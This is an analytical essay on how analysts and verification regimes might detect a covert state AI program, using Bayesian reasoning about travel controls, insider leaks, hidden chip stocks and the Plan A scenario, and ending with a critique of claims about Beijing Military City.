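A speaker's appearance at a conference is as strong evidence against secret work after the travel control as before it. Before the control, 10% of speakers in the program and 85% of the others appeared. Afterwards, 5% and 42.5% did. Both rates halved, so their ratio is unchanged, and an appearance still lowers the estimated probability that the speaker is in the program from 5% to about 0.6%. If officials refuse trips more often to people in the program, an appearance is even stronger evidence against secret work. A government that sent a member abroad as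 cover would reverse this, but it would be taking the risk that the control exists to prevent.

India had to disguise its scientists as soldiers to hide them before its 1998 nuclear tests. A secret AI team in China could go unnoticed without disguises, because travel controls keep other researchers at home too. The controls may also reduce foreign collaborations and visiting posts, so an analyst should not count a drop in either as independent evidence of a secret program.

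Differences among researchers subject to travel controls could still be informative. If officials regularly approved trips for most of a company's senior researchers but never for one small team, and that team also stopped publishing, the general approval requirement would not explain the difference. An analyst would need to know who had applied, because people who expect a refusal may not apply.

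The same absence would be stronger evidence about an American company, since its researchers generally do not need government permission to travel, though those with security clearances must report foreign trips. If several regular speakers from one American laboratory stopped going abroad at the same time, an analyst could not attribute this to a national travel rule and would have to consider the employer's travel policy, job changes and possible classified work.

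## Estimates of how likely a covert AI program is to be noticed

When a laboratory's regular speakers stop going abroad, an analyst can conclude at most that secret work has become somewhat more likely. Governments negotiating over AI would want to know how likely a rival's hidden program is to be discovered, which is a different question. No public study appears to have measured this. Researchers have instead judged how well different kinds of evidence would work, or estimated how much computing power a state could hide.

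### What insiders could reveal

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check that states follow rules on large-scale AI, which they define as work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Three rely on equipment, such as security features inside chips or sensors that measure a data center's power use, and the other three are forms of personnel-based verification. The paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, but it is a working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

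They consider the personnel methods the easiest to start. Inspectors could use them with little preparation, while states could probably get around the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it. They rate the effectiveness of all three personnel methods as unclear:

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs | Simple, with precedents, and ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
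| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | One state may be able to do it alone | More adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

Nobody has a good basis for estimating how likely these methods are to detect a covert AI program. The likelihood isn't necessarily low, but a government using these methods would not know how much to rely on them.

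Baker and colleagues describe the six methods as largely independent. That is plausible for a sensor and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, which all depend on the program's staff. A small, loyal team is unlikely to produce a whistleblower, and its members would also lie well in interviews and be hard to recruit as spies. If each of these three methods misses a hidden program half the time and the misses are independent, all three miss it in one case in eight. If the misses all result from the team's loyalty, all three could miss it in nearly half of cases.

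Scher lists eight measures against covert projects and ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits. He puts whistleblowers first, then intelligence on organizations and people already known to be high-risk, then the search for unknown ones. Polygraphs and sting operations come last. He suggests rewarding informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to a whistleblower's family, though China's recent travel controls on some relatives of AI executives would make that offer harder to accept. Large rewards would presumably also attract false reports.

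Interviews and inspections have precedents. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at the plants they visit, and a member state may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has yet done so. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks that even an unreliable test could be useful for prompting further investigation, but this depends on there being enough investigators to follow up the false alarms.

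A ban on frontier research would change which signs are useful. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. People who obeyed the ban and people who secretly broke it would all stop publishing on the subject, so a publication silence would be little evidence of a covert program (its likelihood ratio would be close to 1). Monitoring the literature, as the IAEA does for nuclear research, would then mostly catch people who broke the ban openly. Employment records might become more useful, because researchers who obeyed would need other jobs, and it would be hard to explain why several hundred of them had no visible new job.

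### How many people would have to keep the secret

Scher cites estimates that inspectors would need to watch anywhere from thousands of people (the technical staff of the leading companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and the employees of AI chip companies). He considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. A single program would need fewer people. If a secret program were as large as the contributor lists that Baker and colleagues counted, it would draw about 1% to 6% of a pool of 20,000 researchers.

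These counts allow a rough calculation of the chance of a leak. Suppose each member of a secret team has one chance in a thousand per year of revealing it to outsiders who believe the report, and that the members act independently. For a team of N people over three years:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^(3N)

The last column repeats the calculation for a team that needs only a tenth as many people because AI systems do most of the research:

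| Team the size of | People | Chance of a leak in three years | Chance with a tenth of the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's list | 287 | 58% | 8% |
| Llama 3's list | 529 | 80% | 15% |
| Gemini's list | 1,254 | 98% | 31% |

The rate of one convincing leak per thousand person-years is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. Iraq's nuclear program, which had an estimated staff of 27,000, suggests that this rate is far too high for a police state. If the program averaged half that size over ten years, it used 135,000 person-years of work and should have produced about 135 convincing leaks. Yet inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq had lost a war. At one leak per 100,000 person-years, the program would have produced about one or two. At that rate, the three AI teams would have only a 1–4% chance of a leak in three years.

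AI researchers may be more likely to talk than Iraqi workers were. Many have worked abroad, reporters follow their careers, and rival employers would gladly hire them. Most of the Iraqi workers also probably did not know what they were helping to build. Insiders exposed China's secret project to build a chipmaking machine, though only after it had recruited for years. But that case is known only because somebody talked, so it can't show how often insiders talk.

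### When AI systems do the research

Companies are already trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers. Scher expects people to matter much less to this work within several years, and thinks AI systems might do nearly all of it by the time an international agreement took effect. This would weaken almost every indicator based on people. If a covert program needed thirty researchers instead of three hundred, the state could choose them more carefully, and they could leave universities and companies without anyone seeing a pattern. If they averaged one paper every two years, a gap in their publications would not stand out.

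Scher also sees an advantage for inspectors, because recording everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of researchers. His 28 possible measures include checks on what AI systems are asked to do. These checks would work at data centers that states had declared, but not at a hidden laboratory running its own copies of the systems. Scher points out that copying an AI system is trivial and that small models can run on consumer hardware.

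A hidden program might still have a sizable staff after automating its research, because it would need people to obtain the chips, run the data center, maintain the power supply and guard the building. Automating the research would do little to reduce that work and might even increase it, since replacing researchers with AI systems takes more computing power. Analysts would then do better to look for electricians and chip brokers than for famous scientists, although electricians and brokers have ordinary skills and change jobs without attracting notice.

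The same change would also cause more false alarms. If open companies need fewer researchers, they will hire less and publish fewer papers, and some well-known people will leave the field. An analyst comparing 2028 with 2024 could mistake these declines and departures for a covert transfer of staff to the state.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

Some of the most detailed public figures on hidden AI programs concern chips rather than people. They come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI work and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. A supplement considers how a country might cheat by running a covert project.

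The supplement starts with the number of chips China could keep out of the agreement. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, most AI chips are hard to hide because they are in data centers that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia. Only a few factories can make new AI chips, and both countries would send inspectors there to see where the chips went.

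The supplement assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips. It does not yet account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later.

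In the version of the story where China cheats, the covert program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those are doing AI research, so the covert program has about one two-hundredth of the computing power of open research. The project's forecasters treat computing power as a main driver of progress, so they expect the covert program to fall far behind unless it obtains the others' methods. To limit that risk, their plan lets open research advance through more chips instead of better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret laboratory. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that the covert program would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

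Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5%, slightly above the top of the supplement's range. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of the plan, say about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. These figures agree, but they are not separate confirmation, because both sources summarize the same plan and Astral Codex Ten's author wrote some of it.

The supplement's range estimates how much a cheat could hide, given inspectors, customer records and a competent American government. None of those inspections exist today. The range is also easily misread as a 98.6% chance of catching a cheat. Even without "unambiguous" evidence, the United States might be quite suspicious, for example because of a defector's account and some odd shipping papers.

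Chip smuggling provides the best available check on these figures. American export rules ban the sale of many advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000. Outsiders have therefore found evidence of about 45% of the smuggled computing power if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the top of the range is right.

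Smuggling on that scale is larger than the covert program in the *Plan A* story, although the world had far fewer chips in 2025 than it has in the story's 2029. It also took place without the inspections that *Plan A* assumes. Still, prosecutors and reporters found enough evidence to show that large-scale smuggling was happening, though they could not trace most of the chips. A covert AI program might come to light in a similar way. The smuggled chips are not evidence of one, because Chinese companies have the same reasons to buy them as a secret laboratory would.

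### Objections to the estimate

The most serious objection, raised by a reader in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that researchers who can still share ideas freely might discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. It would then hardly matter that a covert program had only 0.25% of the world's chips. Another reader elsewhere calculated that 1.5 million H100s could run more than a million simulated people if somebody found a method as efficient as the brain. The calculation uses a common estimate that a human brain performs about as many calculations as one H100.

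Defenders reply that most algorithmic progress depends on computing power. One commenter put the share at about 90%, though this is not a measurement. Scher's sources partly support both sides. Many innovations need so few chips that no known method could reliably detect them, but people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. A covert team might therefore develop many innovations unnoticed and still need a large, more visible cluster to learn which ones work at scale.

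An agreement would be harder to verify if both governments knew of a very efficient method and kept it from the public. A critic who wanted research restricted had proposed stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A reader pointed out that each government would then know the method and could use it secretly. Neither could check on the other by counting chips, so the agreement would depend on both being too afraid of the technology to use it.

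Other critics think the project worries too much. One argued that governments frightened enough to sign such an agreement would probably not cheat, and put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert program at over 70%. The critic also thought most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden stock would shrink and could not be replenished. The reply was that fear alone would not remove the temptation to cheat, because even a government that thinks AI is very dangerous could gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the agreement allows.

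The 70% figure is a guess. If an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a covert program exists, and agencies with a 70% chance of finding such a program search and find nothing, the probability falls to about 1.6%. If the agencies had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 4%. Baker and colleagues could not say whether 70% or 20% is closer to the truth for the personnel methods.

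Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario assumes the political change it depends on. He notes that its individual authors give it only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that they see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years, or a little over 6% a year. A covert program that needs more than a decade might therefore outlast the inspections meant to find it. A state might also start small and wait for the agreement to fail.

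The forecasters write that they remain substantially uncertain, that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal. They also think covert projects are much more worrying if an agreement starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

Countries could look for hidden chips without any agreement. A report on automated AI research from IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. The agencies would not have the customer records and inspectors that make the *Plan A* estimates so favorable.

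### Combining weak signs

Since chips can stay hidden and insiders may keep quiet, analysts will often have only a few weak signs. Whether several weak signs make a strong case depends on whether they have the same cause.

Take an imaginary Chinese laboratory with a 5% chance of hosting a covert program. Its researchers have stopped speaking at foreign conferences, stopped writing papers with foreign colleagues, and stopped taking visiting posts abroad. The analyst thinks each of the first two signs is twice as likely if there is a program, and the last one 1.5 times as likely. All the figures are invented:

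| | If there is a program | If there is none | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign conferences | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| No foreign co-authors | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| No visiting posts | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| All three, if independent | 21.6% | 3.6% | 6 |
| All three, if one travel policy causes them | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If the signs are independent, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios. The combined ratio of 6 raises the probability of a program from 5% to 24%, which would justify an investigation.

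If a single travel policy causes all three signs, as China's controls could, then once the analyst has seen that researchers are absent from conferences, the other two signs add no information. The joint ratio is 2, and the probability rises only to about 10%. Multiplying the three ratios would count the same evidence three times.

A further sign that the travel policy could not have caused would be more useful than another effect of that policy, because an innocent explanation would then need two separate causes. For example, if the laboratory also moved 50 of its engineers to a new site with no public address, and this too had a likelihood ratio of 2, the probability would rise from about 10% to 17%.

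The signs are usually partly related, and the analyst has to judge how closely. One way is to list the possible causes of each sign and see whether the same cause keeps appearing. Another is to look at laboratories that certainly have no program. If the three signs nearly always occur together there too, they should count as one sign.

### Screening many organizations

The calculation so far concerns one laboratory that was already under suspicion. A flag is weaker evidence when an analyst screens a list of organizations with no prior reason to suspect any of them. If the list has 200 organizations, at most one of which hosts a covert program, and the indicators wrongly flag 5% of innocent organizations, the analyst will get about ten false alarms. Even if there is a program and the indicators are certain to catch it, only about one in eleven flagged organizations hosts it. If the indicators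 have a 60% chance of catching it, the chance that any particular flagged organization hosts it is about 6%.

The 5% starting estimate for the single laboratory would be far too high here. If each of the 200 organizations had a 5% chance of hosting a program, there would be about ten programs. If there is at most one, the starting estimate for an organization picked from the list is no more than 0.5%. Analysts can make this mistake without noticing when they form an estimate for the most suspicious laboratory they know and apply it to all the others.

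Screening is still useful if it helps investigators decide where to look next. Suppose they follow up the ten or so flagged organizations with a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with former staff, which correctly indicates a real program 70% of the time and wrongly indicates one 10% of the time. An organization flagged by both the screening and the interviews has about a 30% chance of hosting the program. This estimate holds only if the interviews aren't wrong for the same reasons as the original indicators. For example, former staff who have noticed only that nobody travels anymore would add very little to indicators that already reflect reduced travel.

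Screening individuals creates the same problem on a larger scale. If a covert team of 300 belonged to a pool of 20,000 researchers, indicators as accurate as those above would flag 180 members of the team and 985 other people, so about 15% of those flagged would be in the program. In a pool of 20 million, the upper end of the range Scher cites, the indicators would flag the same 180 members along with about a million other people.

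A team, unlike a lone researcher, can be exposed by what its members do together. The 985 innocent people flagged in the smaller pool would mostly be scattered among different employers and cities, while many of the 180 might have left their posts in the same half-year or moved to the same district. An analyst who maps the flagged names could notice such a cluster even though each name alone is nearly worthless as evidence. A larger pool will contain more accidental clusters, however, and a team of thirty might not form a visible one.

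### Beijing Military City and the problem of expected concealment

Some suspicions are hard to test because their supporters expect the evidence to be hidden. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex under construction in southwest Beijing could conceal a data center for general AI. He cites Financial Times reporting that the site covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the size of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Satellite images could not show what is underground, and the complex's stated military purpose would explain the guards and give the government "plausible deniability".

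Webster raises the possibility that a state might hide a large AI program inside a military site that needs heavy security anyway. This is reasonable, and housing such work at a military site would not be surprising in China, which has put a serving general in charge of one AI laboratory in Beijing.

None of the facts he lists is evidence of a secret data center, though, because a military headquarters without one would also have guards, tunnels and a lot of land. If guards are practically certain in both cases, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the same is true of the tunnels, since armies commonly put command posts underground. An analyst who thought there was a 1% chance of a secret data center before reading about the complex should still think so afterwards.

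His size comparison does not help much either. He compares the Beijing site's 1,500 acres with about 92 acres for a data center that Meta is planning in Richland Parish, Louisiana. But 92 acres, or roughly four million square feet, is the floor space Meta announced for its buildings, and the land around them covers more than 2,000 acres. The Beijing site could hold a large data center, but so could many sites with other uses, such as airports.

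Missing evidence causes the bigger problem because analysts can explain it away as concealment. If they see no power line to a suspected data center, they can suppose the cables are underground, and if no researchers seem to work there, they can suppose the work is secret. Analysts who treat a discovery as proof and an empty search as a sign of good concealment can never lower their estimate of the probability that the data center exists. By Bayes' theorem, if finding a power line would raise that probability, a proper search that finds none must lower it.

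Analysts can decide in advance which signs of a hidden data center would be hard to conceal. The covert program in the *Plan A* story has half a million H100 chips, which would draw at least 350 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to leave the site. They could therefore look for new high-voltage lines and transformers, cooling equipment, warm water in nearby rivers, or snow that melts early.

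Suppose the analyst thinks engineers would have a 20% chance of hiding all the heat from a data center of that size. If several winters of thermal images show nothing unusual, the probability that the data center exists falls from 1% to about 0.2%. The 20% already allows for exceptionally good engineers, so a supporter of the theory cannot cite their skill as a reason to raise the estimate. If the images did show a few hundred megawatts of unexplained heat, the probability would rise sharply, and it would make sense to ask which researchers had moved to that part of Beijing.

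A Chinese analyst could make Webster's argument about almost any large American base, since many have underground facilities, restricted airspace and a declared purpose that explains the security. The American government also has better access to advanced chips. The argument is therefore no better evidence of a secret AI laboratory in Beijing than of one beneath a base in Colorado or Nevada.
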